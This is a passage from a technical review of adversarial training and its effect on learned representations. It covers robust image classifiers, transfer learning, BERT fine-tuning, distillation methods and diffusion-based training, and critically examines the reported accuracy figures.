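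This would explain why CIFAR-10 benefits from large budgets. The experiments enlarge its small images to ImageNet size. If each side becomes eight times longer, every original pixel covers 64 new ones, and the Euclidean distance between two images grows roughly eightfold. A difference of length 0.5 becomes about 4, which is larger than the changes that training with a budget of 3 makes a network insensitive to.

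To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them. The table gives results for ResNet-50.

| New task | Original images, ordinary | Original images, ε = 3 | Shrunken images, ordinary | Shrunken images, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 79.4% | 58.0% | 79.5% |
| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 28.6% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 37.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
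| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Pet breeds | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| Scenes | 54.7% | 49.3% | 23.6% | 33.9% |

With the original images, the robust network was better on only three of the 12 datasets. With shrunken images, it was better on all 12. Shrinking didn't change what the images showed or their labels, so distance in subject matter can't explain the reversal.

The robust network may also have done better partly because its deep layers tolerate blur. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again blurs it, and Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues found that the last layers of ordinary networks handle blurred images worse than earlier layers do. Probing the middle layers of both networks would help to separate this explanation from the one Salman and colleagues propose, but they used only the penultimate layer. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

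The apparent disagreement between the two studies over whether robust networks transfer better is mostly due to the choice of budget. Terzi and colleagues used a budget of 3 for every transfer from ImageNet. At that budget, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 also did worse than an ordinary one on birds, cars and flowers. Salman and colleagues' headline results are better because they could choose a much smaller budget for those tasks. On pets, their ResNet-50 did best at a budget of 0.03, with 91.3% accuracy, which fell to 87.8% at 1 and 76.7% at 5.

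Some of the advantage at small budgets may be unrelated to robustness. In the widest network, replacing ordinary training with adversarial training at a budget of 0.01 raised accuracy on food from 65.0% to 69.3% and on aircraft from 35.7% to 43.8%. Larger budgets added little or nothing. A perturbation of length 0.01, spread over the whole image, changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of one of its 256 levels. In ResNet-50, the same change in training left accuracy on food almost unchanged. Perhaps the widest ordinarily trained network transferred badly by chance, in which case several of the headline gains are too large.

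The same doubt applies to the effect of width. Salman and colleagues found that robust networks kept improving as they got wider, while ordinary ones levelled off or got worse. On CIFAR-10, the three widths of ResNet-50, from narrowest to widest, reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.5% accuracy when trained with a budget of 3, and 79.6%, 81.3% and 79.8% with ordinary training. The drop to 79.8% comes from that same widest ordinary network.

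The large gains on the CIFAR datasets are more convincing, because they appear in every architecture and grow steadily with the budget up to about 3. They also appear with a maximum-norm budget. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.2% with ordinary training to 93.4% with a budget of 4/255, even though its accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 12 points.

### Retraining the whole network

The gaps shrink when researchers update all the trained network's weights on the new task. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the robust networks' lead on CIFAR-100 fell from 21 points to 3. Ordinary networks matched them on cars and did slightly better on flowers and pets. An earlier study found that ordinary networks had better clean accuracy after transfer, so the result may depend on the training recipe.

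Accuracy on the original task still matters. Among six architectures adversarially trained with a budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better after retraining on CIFAR-10, and the relationship was closer than for ordinary networks (R² of 0.97 against 0.79). But robustness seems to help separately. Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of MNASNet, a small network, from 61.0% to 41.0%, yet after retraining on CIFAR-10 the robust version reached 96.0% and the ordinary version 95.6%. On pets, where fine detail matters, the robust version reached only 64.9%, against 82.7% for the ordinary version.

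Retraining doesn't always make up for missing detail. Terzi and colleagues' robust ImageNet network was still 13 points behind the ordinary one at classifying bird species after they retrained every layer. Salman and colleagues found a gap of less than 2 points for ResNet-50 at the same budget, using a different bird dataset with about five times as many training images. More data may help a network relearn fine distinctions, though the two studies also used different training settings.

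### Newer networks

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not clearly confirm that robust networks transfer better. Many of them concern CLIP, which can classify images without a new linear classifier by choosing the class description that best matches the image, a method called zero-shot classification. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust versions of CLIP did much better under attack on 13 image datasets but lost some accuracy on clean images. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) describes an adversarial fine-tuning method that improves average clean accuracy by 2.5% over an earlier method, FARE, but remains less accurate on clean images than standard CLIP.

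A drop in zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence that the image representations have lost information, because adversarial fine-tuning can move them away from the text representations that CLIP compares them with. A new linear probe might still classify the images just as well. In line with this, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP's training objective distort the image representations, and that penalizing large shifts in them helps preserve zero-shot accuracy. Standard CLIP averaged 62.0% accuracy on 14 clean datasets and 0.05% under AutoAttack at 1/255, so there is a strong reason to accept some loss of clean accuracy.

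*Robustness Tokens* (2025) fits new linear classifiers to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The method makes the network more robust by adding a few learned vectors to its input, without changing the network itself. Linear classifiers for ImageNet and for labelling the parts of a scene performed about as well with the added vectors as without them. This shows that some robustness is possible without much harm to a modern representation, but it doesn't show what adversarial training of the whole network would do.

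Robustness itself can carry over to new tasks, even in other kinds of model. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) reports an experiment with frozen speech models and linear classifiers. Making the representations more stable at every layer raised accuracy under attack by an average of 46.4 points across 12 combinations of model and task. Moving the classifier's boundaries further from the examples added another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Most of the gain in robustness therefore came from stabilizing the representations, though how the new classifier uses them also matters.

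*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. It proves that, after adversarial training on a family of simple classification tasks, a deep enough model can approach the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks from that family, using only clean examples of the new task. Clean accuracy can still be lower than with ordinary training, however much data there is.

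### Do robust networks classify images as people do?

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that adversarial training leads networks to use features closer to those people use, and Salman and colleagues gave this as one reason why robust networks might transfer well. Inversion seems to support the suggestion about features, since two images with similar robust representations usually look alike. But a network can represent the same features as a person and still divide images into categories differently.

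Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". They made 1,008 such images from eight classes and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Ten people judged each image.

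Each network agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it and another classifier disagree, about the same as guessing. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The average agreement with people over all four networks had to be 50% by design, because the two classifiers always disagreed and every human answer therefore matched exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people closely while the others did badly, but no network did.

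A fairer comparison involves networks that were not used to create the images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers, which agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. There was no sign that the more robust networks agreed with participants more often.

Adversarial training only controls how a network behaves within a small distance of its training images. The generated pictures can be much further away, where the training objective doesn't determine their class. The study didn't compare robust networks with ordinary ones, so robust training may still have brought the categories closer to people's. In earlier work with smaller images, when a robust network and an ordinary one gave different answers, people tended to agree with the robust one.

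The study also tested only the networks' final answers. A robust network's deep layers might contain the features that people use, but its classifier might weigh them differently than people do. Training a linear probe to predict the human choices and testing it on new images would show whether the mismatch lies in the representation or in the classifier.

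## Does adversarial training have the same effect in language models?

Adversarial training often has a different effect in language models. It usually starts from a network that has already learned a lot from general text, and ordinary training on a narrow new task overwrites some of that learning. In the experiments that used probes, adversarial training overwrote less of it. The effect on clean accuracy is also less consistent than in image classifiers, with small gains on some tasks and drops on others.

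### Perturbing text

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so attacks on text often replace whole words with similar ones until the network's answer changes. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that, even when only similar words are allowed, a film review in the IMDB dataset has an average of about 6¹⁰⁸ possible combinations of substitutions.

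Much adversarial training for text avoids this search by perturbing embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input. The training objective is the same as for images, except that δ is added to the embeddings instead of the pixels and its Euclidean length is limited. PGD is also similar, but each step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

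Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, justify limiting how much an embedding can change by noting that most word-swapping attacks only allow replacements with similar embeddings. But a changed embedding rarely matches a real word, so an attacker could rarely use it. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, note that researchers often change embeddings this way to improve accuracy on clean text, not to resist attacks.

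### What BERT loses in fine-tuning

BERT first learns to predict hidden words in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To turn it into a classifier, researchers add an output layer and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with four datasets: DBpedia (topics of encyclopedia entries), SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences), AG News (news topics) and MR (positive or negative film reviews). For each dataset, they fine-tuned one network normally and another on embeddings perturbed by 20 steps of PGD.

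They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to the last layer to predict each word's part of speech, the type of grammatical link between two words, and the word that each word depends on (parsing). In "the red car", for example, "red" depends on "car". The table gives the probes' accuracy on clean text.

| Fine-tuning | Parts of speech | Type of link | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 92.1% | 79.3% |
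| DBpedia, ordinary | 93.6% | 90.5% | 74.9% |
| DBpedia, adversarial | 93.9% | 91.2% | 76.4% |
| SUBJ, ordinary | 92.7% | 89.7% | 72.7% |
| SUBJ, adversarial | 93.3% | 90.6% | 74.8% |
| AG News, ordinary | 91.7% | 88.2% | 69.7% |
| AG News, adversarial | 93.1% | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| MR, ordinary | 90.9% | 87.5% | 66.6% |
| MR, adversarial | 93.3% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

Fine-tuning lowered every score, and adversarial fine-tuning always lowered it less. For parsing, it prevented between about 30% and 60% of the loss.

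Most of the information loss occurred near the output. Probes parsed most accurately from the eighth of BERT's 12 layers, where the adversarially fine-tuned networks were at least one percentage point ahead of the ordinary ones. The DBpedia network reached 86.3% there, 1.4 points more than BERT without fine-tuning. Accuracy then fell in every network, most sharply in the last two layers, and fine-tuning made the fall steeper. Small non-linear probes on the last layer ranked the networks in the same order at every probe size, so the lost information had probably not just changed to a slightly more complicated form.

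Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, also found a difference at the end of fine-tuned BERT. For attacked inputs, how much the last layer stretched a change depended unusually strongly on the direction of that change. They did not find this in the first nine layers, or in BERT before fine-tuning.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested grammar without fitting a probe. They hid one word in a sentence and checked whether the network scored the correct word above an ungrammatical one. When the hidden word had to agree with an earlier noun, as "himself" does in "the man hurt himself", BERT was right 95.3% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on AG News, its accuracy fell to 65.0% with ordinary training and 90.7% with adversarial training.

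That 26-point gap probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the perturbation budget using tests from the same set. The test also relies on BERT's word-prediction layer, which may no longer fit the representations after fine-tuning, even if a new probe could still extract the information from them. On six tasks from a second set, the adversarially trained networks did better in 20 of 24 comparisons, but usually by a much smaller margin.

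The linear probes are better evidence, but Ebrahimi and colleagues trained each network only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. They also didn't compare adversarial training with random noise, or with ordinary fine-tuning that stopped earlier. Stopping earlier might preserve some grammar too, since the networks' word predictions moved further from BERT's as fine-tuning went on.

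### Why adversarial training might preserve grammar

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning makes a few words dominate. To classify a film review, a network can rely on words like "stunning" and ignore the sentence's structure. They measured how strongly each word's embedding affected the other words' representations and built trees from the results. In three example reviews, the ordinary network's trees linked every word directly to a single dominant word, while the adversarially trained network's trees had more levels.

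Adversarial training pushes a network to rely on more words when the attack is limited by the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Suppose a classifier takes a weighted sum of one number per word, each equal to 1 before the attack. If it gives one word a weight of 10 and ignores the rest, the score is 10, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower it by 5. If it gives ten words a weight of 1 each, the score is also 10, but the same size of perturbation can lower it by only 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6.

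Shuffling the words gave results that fit this explanation. On SUBJ, it lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 81.2% in the ordinary network and from 96.5% to 72.6% in the adversarially trained one, which apparently relied more on word order.

Replacing a layer's output with a much simpler approximation also harmed the adversarially trained networks more. Ebrahimi and colleagues take this to mean that these networks' representations contain more information, though it more directly shows that the networks use more information.

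### Why the image results look different

Adversarial training seems to make the layers of image classifiers separate the classes less sharply, yet it benefits BERT. These results need not conflict, because the experiments measure different things. Most of the image networks were trained from scratch, so measurements on their layers show how well adversarial training builds up class information. BERT's layers already supported parsing before fine-tuning, and the four classification tasks did little to reward it, so the probes measure how much of that ability each kind of training removes.

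Grammar is also not the task BERT was trained on. The deep layers of robust image networks sometimes did better than those of ordinary networks on tasks they weren't trained on too, so the BERT study agrees with some of the transfer results. It doesn't show whether adversarial training makes BERT's layers better or worse at separating the classes it was trained on.

### Does the perturbation have to be adversarial?

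Training with random noise may preserve a pretrained representation at least as well as adversarial training does. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then froze the model and trained a linear layer for each of six other language tasks.

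They compared ordinary fine-tuning with an adversarial smoothness method called SMART and two methods of their own. SMART uses nearly the same penalty as TRADES, but perturbs embeddings and adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. Their methods replace the worst-case perturbation with random noise, and one of them also limits the final classifier's Lipschitz constant to 1.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the worst representations for the other tasks. SMART produced better ones, and one of the two noise methods was best on every task. When the researchers fine-tuned a network on three more tasks in turn, probes for the original task also performed better with their methods than with ordinary fine-tuning.

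The noise may not have been responsible. Its scale was only 0.00001, and the penalty shrinks with the square of the noise. The networks also used dropout, which switches off random activations during training. If dropout switched off different activations in the clean and noisy passes, the penalty may mainly have reduced the effect of dropout. Either way, a representation can apparently gain much of this protection without training against an attack.

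### Stronger attacks and forgetting

Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes a network forget more of what it learned in pretraining. When they trained BERT against synonym substitutions, its weights moved steadily away from their pretrained values, and moved further when the training put more emphasis on robustness. This is weak evidence of lost information, because a network's weights can change a lot without much change in what it computes. Dong and colleagues call distance between weights an imperfect measure for this reason.

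They then added a reward for keeping the fine-tuned features informative about the pretrained ones. On IMDB, this raised accuracy under one attack from 74.8% to 77.2% and clean accuracy from 78.1% to 78.3%. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy rose by 1.8 points under attack and 1.0 point on clean data. So the networks adversarially trained without this reward had probably lost some useful information from the pretrained features.

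This may be compatible with the probe results. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' study, adversarial training changed clean accuracy by less than a point on all four datasets, which suggests the perturbations were mild. Training on mild perturbations might protect a pretrained representation, whereas training against large sets of substitutions might overwrite it. Fitting the same grammar probes to networks trained with each method would test this.

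### Clean accuracy

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) compares several training methods on the same tasks. The table gives BERT's clean accuracy, followed by its average accuracy under three word-swapping attacks. FreeLB++ perturbs embeddings, ASCC trains on mixtures of synonyms' embeddings, and SMAAT, the paper's own method, perturbs the last layer.

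| Training | AG News | IMDB | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% / 34.2% | 92.2% / 8.7% | 97.0% / 8.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% / 47.1% | 93.2% / 32.6% | 95.6% / 10.6% |
| ASCC | 91.6% / 32.1% | 88.5% / 12.9% | 91.5% / 15.8% |
| SMAAT | 94.6% / 73.5% | 92.2% / 67.4% | 97.0% / 75.9% |

FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy on two of the three datasets, and did the same for RoBERTa. ASCC lowered clean accuracy on all three for both networks. Adversarial training can therefore reduce clean accuracy in language models too, depending on the perturbations.

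The effect also varies by task. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that embedding perturbations raised BERT's accuracy by 1.2 points on film-review sentiment and 0.9 points on a sentence-pair task, but lowered it from 39.4% to 36.0% on HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning.

On HellaSWAG, the attack fooled the classifier but moved the last layer's representation no more than random noise did. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the attack so that it also pushed the representation away from its clean direction. Training against this attack, which disturbed the deep layers more, raised clean accuracy to 40.5%.

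### The intrinsic-dimension account

In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025), the published version of the 2024 work, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues attribute the contrast with vision to where perturbed representations lie. Natural inputs fill only one region of the space of possible representations, known as the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave this region, and that training on adversarial examples that stay inside it improves clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues propose that perturbations mainly improve robustness when they leave the region and mainly improve clean accuracy when they stay inside it.

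The kind a layer produces should depend on its intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe its representations. Points along a bent wire in a room have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 1, and almost any small push moves a point off the wire. If the points filled the room, their intrinsic dimension would be 3, and most small pushes would leave a point among the others.

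To estimate the dimension I, the researchers find each point's two nearest neighbours and divide the larger distance by the smaller. The probability that this ratio exceeds 2 is

P(ratio > 2) = 2⁻ᴵ

which is one half for a line and about one in a thousand for ten dimensions. They then divide I by the number of activations in the layer.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the result fell with depth, and attacked texts moved further from the main directions of variation in clean texts. The trends were mostly reversed in three image networks and three text-generating models. So perturbing the input should improve clean accuracy in BERT, but in an image classifier it should mainly add robustness and somewhat reduce clean accuracy.

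The best support comes from experiments that vary which layer the attack perturbs during training. When researchers perturbed later layers of BERT, its accuracy under a word-swapping attack was higher, and its accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. But perturbing only the last layer of a vision transformer or Llama-2-7B made the model little more robust than ordinary training did.

The comparison between kinds of network is less convincing because the researchers used different attacks for each, with word swaps for BERT, PGD for images and added strings of text for the generative models. The distances may therefore partly reflect the attack. In convolutional networks, the upward trend also depends on dividing the dimension by layer size. Without this division, the dimension rises and then falls.

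Some results in text are hard to reconcile with this account. On AG News, ASCC lowered both BERT's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, though under this account perturbations on either side of the boundary should improve one of them. The account would also have to explain why the same kind of perturbation helps BERT with sentiment but harms it on HellaSWAG. And it doesn't separate the effect of network type from that of pretraining, though pretraining alone may explain much of the contrast.

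SMAAT freezes everything below the classifier, so its results provide little evidence about changes in deep layers. If its robustness is real, the last layer of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT already contains class information that a better classifier can use under attack. But these attacks use the network's class probabilities to choose words, and the probabilities would provide little guidance if the classifier were almost always certain. The gains therefore need testing with attacks that don't depend on those probabilities.

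### Models that generate text

Adversarial training of generative models often perturbs hidden layers, which is called latent adversarial training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains that this avoids the computation needed to search for attack words. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a recipe that uses 16 steps of PGD to search for perturbations to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24 that make a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely. The recipe then trains the model to favor the harmless answer despite these perturbations.

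Nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that uses probes to measure how adversarial training affects a generative model's representations, though it would be easy to miss one. If a model resists harmful requests better after training, that doesn't show that the information in its representations has changed, because the model could have learned to use the same information differently.

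Existing methods could answer this question. *Structured but Silent* (2026) fits linear probes at every layer of ordinary generative models, using the representation of the prompt's last token before the model starts to answer. Researchers could run the same probes on a model before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after latent adversarial training on the same examples. They would need the ordinary fine-tuned version to tell whether any loss of information came from the perturbations or from fine-tuning itself.

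## Can training add robustness without weakening the representation?

Several methods lose less accuracy on clean images than standard adversarial training does, but none of those tested with probes has produced a network that matches an ordinary one on clean images and also resists strong attacks.

A fair test measures probe accuracy on both clean and perturbed images, with the pixels perturbed specifically to fool the probe. Accuracy on perturbed images can rise because a layer gave up detail that is useful on clean images in exchange for stability. Accuracy on clean images doesn't show how robust the layer is. For example, the spectral penalty on hidden layers preserved clean probe accuracy, but nobody tested it at the level of robustness that adversarial training reaches.

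### Distilling a robust student from an ordinary teacher

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) uses distillation to train robust networks without labels. Its teacher is an ordinary network that represents clean images well but is not robust. The student must keep the useful part of that representation while becoming robust.

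Earlier methods combined contrastive learning and adversarial training in a single stage, often with 1,000 epochs of attacks. DeACL, published in 2022, split the work into two stages, so only the student network's 100 epochs involve attacks. DeACL compares the student's representations directly with the teacher's. ProFeAT adds a projection head, a small two-layer network on top of the representation during training.

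1. Train the teacher and its head for 1,000 epochs with SimCLR, a contrastive method, then freeze both.
2. Start the student from the teacher's weights and give it the same frozen head.
3. For each image, give the teacher a lightly cropped version and the student a more heavily altered one, with changes to colour and contrast, for example.
4. Run five steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attack tries to move the student's head output away from the teacher's, and the student's representation away from its clean value.
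5. Update the student to reduce the loss below.
6. At the end, remove the head, freeze the student and fit a linear probe on clean images.

For an image x with perturbation δ, the loss is

−cos(T(x), S(x)) − β · cos(S(x), S(x + δ))

where T and S are the teacher's and student's vectors and cos is their cosine similarity. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher on clean images. The second is a smoothness term, with a weight β of 8, that keeps the student's clean and perturbed vectors alike. ProFeAT computes this loss once on the representations and once on the heads' outputs, and averages the two. DeACL uses only the representations.

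The table gives linear-probe results for WideResNet-34-10, a large convolutional network. AutoAttack targeted the probe and the frozen network together. For TRADES, which uses labels, Addepalli and colleagues also froze the network and fitted a new probe.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.5% | 51.6% | 59.9% | 25.7% |
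| DeACL | 83.8% | 48.9% | 52.9% | 23.8% |
| ProFeAT | 87.6% | 52.0% | 61.1% | 26.8% |

ProFeAT beat DeACL on both measures, and its largest gain was about 8 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. The advantage was much smaller in ResNet-18, where ProFeAT's clean accuracy was less than 2 points higher than DeACL's on each dataset and its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 1 point lower on CIFAR-10. Width also helped robust networks in Salman and colleagues' transfer experiments.

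### Why the head protects the features

The teacher learned to match altered copies of the same image rather than to classify images. Addepalli and colleagues argue that features useful for classification are therefore sparse in its last layer, and that copying this layer directly makes them sparser. Matching the outputs of a head instead constrains the student less, because different representations can produce the same output. Suppose the head outputs the larger of two features. It outputs 3 for both a teacher with features (3, 1) and a student with features (1, 3), although the cosine similarity between their representations is only 0.6.

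An experiment on CIFAR-100 with a trainable head fits this explanation. Adding the head reduced the cosine similarity between the teacher's and student's representations from 0.78 to 0.18. Clean probe accuracy rose from 50.7% to 57.5%, and robust accuracy hardly changed. But a head with a single linear layer also allows different representations to give the same output, and it barely helped, so this freedom can't be the whole explanation.

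When Addepalli and colleagues distilled the same teacher with no adversarial attack, clean probe accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9% without a projection head and rose to 73.1% with one. Much of the accuracy that DeACL seems to lose by training for robustness may therefore be lost because the student copies the teacher too closely.

The head and the image alterations contribute different things. Added to DeACL separately, the head raised clean probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.9% to 57.7% with almost no gain in robustness. The heavier alterations raised robust accuracy from 24.7% to 27.1% and left clean accuracy unchanged. (These robust figures come from GAMA, a faster attack whose results are close to AutoAttack's.)

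ProFeAT reduces the loss in clean probe accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-100, the teacher's clean probe accuracy was 70.9% and the student's was 61.1%, a loss of 9.8 points. Without the head, and with everything else the same, the loss was 15.5 points, so the head prevented more than a third of it. Some of the class information that the linear probe missed may still be present in a non-linear form. A probe with a hidden layer raised the student's clean accuracy to 63.8%, though its robust accuracy fell by about a point, and the teacher's clean accuracy might also have risen with such a probe.

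ProFeAT's features also transferred fairly well. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given new probes for STL-10, ProFeAT reached 69.9% accuracy on clean images and 31.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 67.2% and 30.5% for TRADES. The comparison didn't include an ordinary network, so we can't tell how much adversarial training still weakens the features for other tasks.

### Pulling each class together

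ProFeAT doesn't use labels until the final probe. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, used them from the start, to control how the penultimate layer arranges the classes. Their method, AFA, perturbs each image so that its representation moves away from clean images of its own class and towards those of other classes. Training then pulls it back. For a perturbed image with representation z′, the loss is the average, over clean images p of the same class, of

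−log( exp(z′ · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z′ · z_a / τ) )

where a runs over all the clean images in the batch and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. The loss is small when z′ is much closer to its own class than to the others. Like SimCLR, AFA computes it on the output of a temporary head. Park and colleagues then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on perturbed images, which amounts to a linear probe.

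Park and colleagues arrived at this method by measuring nearest-neighbour accuracy at every layer. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the training image with the most similar representation. It isn't linear, so either it or a linear probe can succeed where the other fails. At the first layer, it was about equally accurate on clean images and on images perturbed to make the network misclassify them. The gap between the two accuracies grew with depth, and at the penultimate layer each was close to the network's own accuracy on the same kind of image. This happened with both ordinary and adversarial training. They concluded that poorly arranged classes in the deep layers cause errors on both clean and perturbed images.

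The table compares the accuracy of linear probes on the penultimate layer of ResNet-18s with the networks' final accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour | CIFAR-10, network | CIFAR-100, nearest neighbour | CIFAR-100, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% / 0% | 92.9% / 0% | 74.5% / 0% | 75.1% / 0% |
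| PGD | 81.8% / 47.8% | 83.8% / 49.2% | 50.8% / 28.3% | 57.7% / 25.8% |
| AFA | 83.0% / 53.8% | 91.0% / 57.8% | 35.7% / 24.9% | 66.1% / 30.0% |

With a linear classifier, AFA recovered most of the clean accuracy that PGD training lost on CIFAR-10 and about half of what it lost on CIFAR-100. But its nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 15 points lower than that of PGD training, which is strange for a method designed to group images by class. If the figures are right, AFA made the classes easier to separate with flat boundaries but placed more images close to images of other classes. It would then have reduced the loss of accuracy for linear probes and increased it for methods that rely on distances between images.

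The figures may be wrong. Park and colleagues also report that AFA's network and its nearest-neighbour classifier gave the same answer for 95.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Two classifiers that agree this often can differ in accuracy by at most 4.7 points, but the gap in the table is 8.1 points. Either the measurements come from different networks or one of them is wrong.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain. AFA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 19.0% under AutoAttack, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly when PGD took more steps, which suggests that PGD was searching poorly. The baselines also look weak. Park and colleagues' best TRADES network reached 40.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 47.6% for the same architecture in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues' TRADES network was more robust than AFA (23.1%) but less accurate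 on clean images (59.1%), so AFA may have gained some of its clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

When Park and colleagues added AFA to a stronger method that trains on a million generated images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.9% to 91.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.1% to 62.9%. AFA seems to reduce the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes, but by much less than its first results suggest.

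### Training on generated images

Training on images from a diffusion model, which can turn pure noise into new images, has raised both clean and robust accuracy by more than any of the loss changes described here. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Huang and colleagues, the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the classifier's training set contained no new photographs.

Their own addition is to also use the diffusion model's internal features. During adversarial training, they pass a slightly noisy copy of each image through the frozen diffusion model and record its features. They train a small head to predict those features from the classifier's representation of the perturbed image. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

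| Generated images | Network | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% / 55.3% | 89.2% / 57.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% / 63.4% | 92.3% / 64.1% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% / 67.3% | 93.2% / 67.9% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.4% / 71.3% | 95.1% / 72.0% |

The rows also differ in architecture and training time, so the number of images doesn't explain all of the improvement. The WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a million images and for 2,400 with 20 million, so the improvement also took more computation. The diffusion features helped most when there were no generated images, adding 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

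On ImageNet, generated images improved robustness more than diffusion features did, but improved clean accuracy less. Four million generated images raised a vision transformer's clean accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 51.6% to 54.9%. With the diffusion features alone, these accuracies were 76.2% and 53.0%.

Better accuracy doesn't show that the deep layers kept more information, and Huang and colleagues didn't fit linear probes to their robust classifiers. In their closest measurement, they ranked the directions in the representation by how much clean images varied along them, then counted how many of the top directions they had to keep to recover 99% of the network's clean accuracy.

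| Training on CIFAR-10 | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 14 |
| With diffusion features | 42 |
| With generated images | 11 |
| With both | 15 |

Generated images concentrated the class information in slightly fewer directions, while the diffusion features spread it over more. Neither number measures the information in the remaining directions, which the classifier doesn't need but a probe for another task could use. Huang and colleagues also found that a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the representations more accurately after either change, but that measures how easily a representation splits into separate features, not how useful it is. More data clearly reduces the loss of performance on the training task, but its effect on other tasks is unknown.

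The choice of features to imitate matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion features with those of three other pretrained models, including CLIP, training on ImageNet collapsed within a few epochs, even when the model was trained to match them much less strongly. Yet ProFeAT learned successfully from SimCLR features, perhaps because its student starts from the teacher's weights and doesn't have to minimize a classification loss at the same time.

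Classifiers built on diffusion features are much less accurate on clean images and not robust enough to replace adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on frozen diffusion features with no adversarial training. They were 71% to 82% accurate on clean images, compared with 97.9% for an ordinary vision transformer, and seemed much more robust. However, the method adds random noise to the input when it classifies an image. When Huang and colleagues attacked one version using gradients averaged over this noise, its accuracy under attack fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

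### Pretraining without labels

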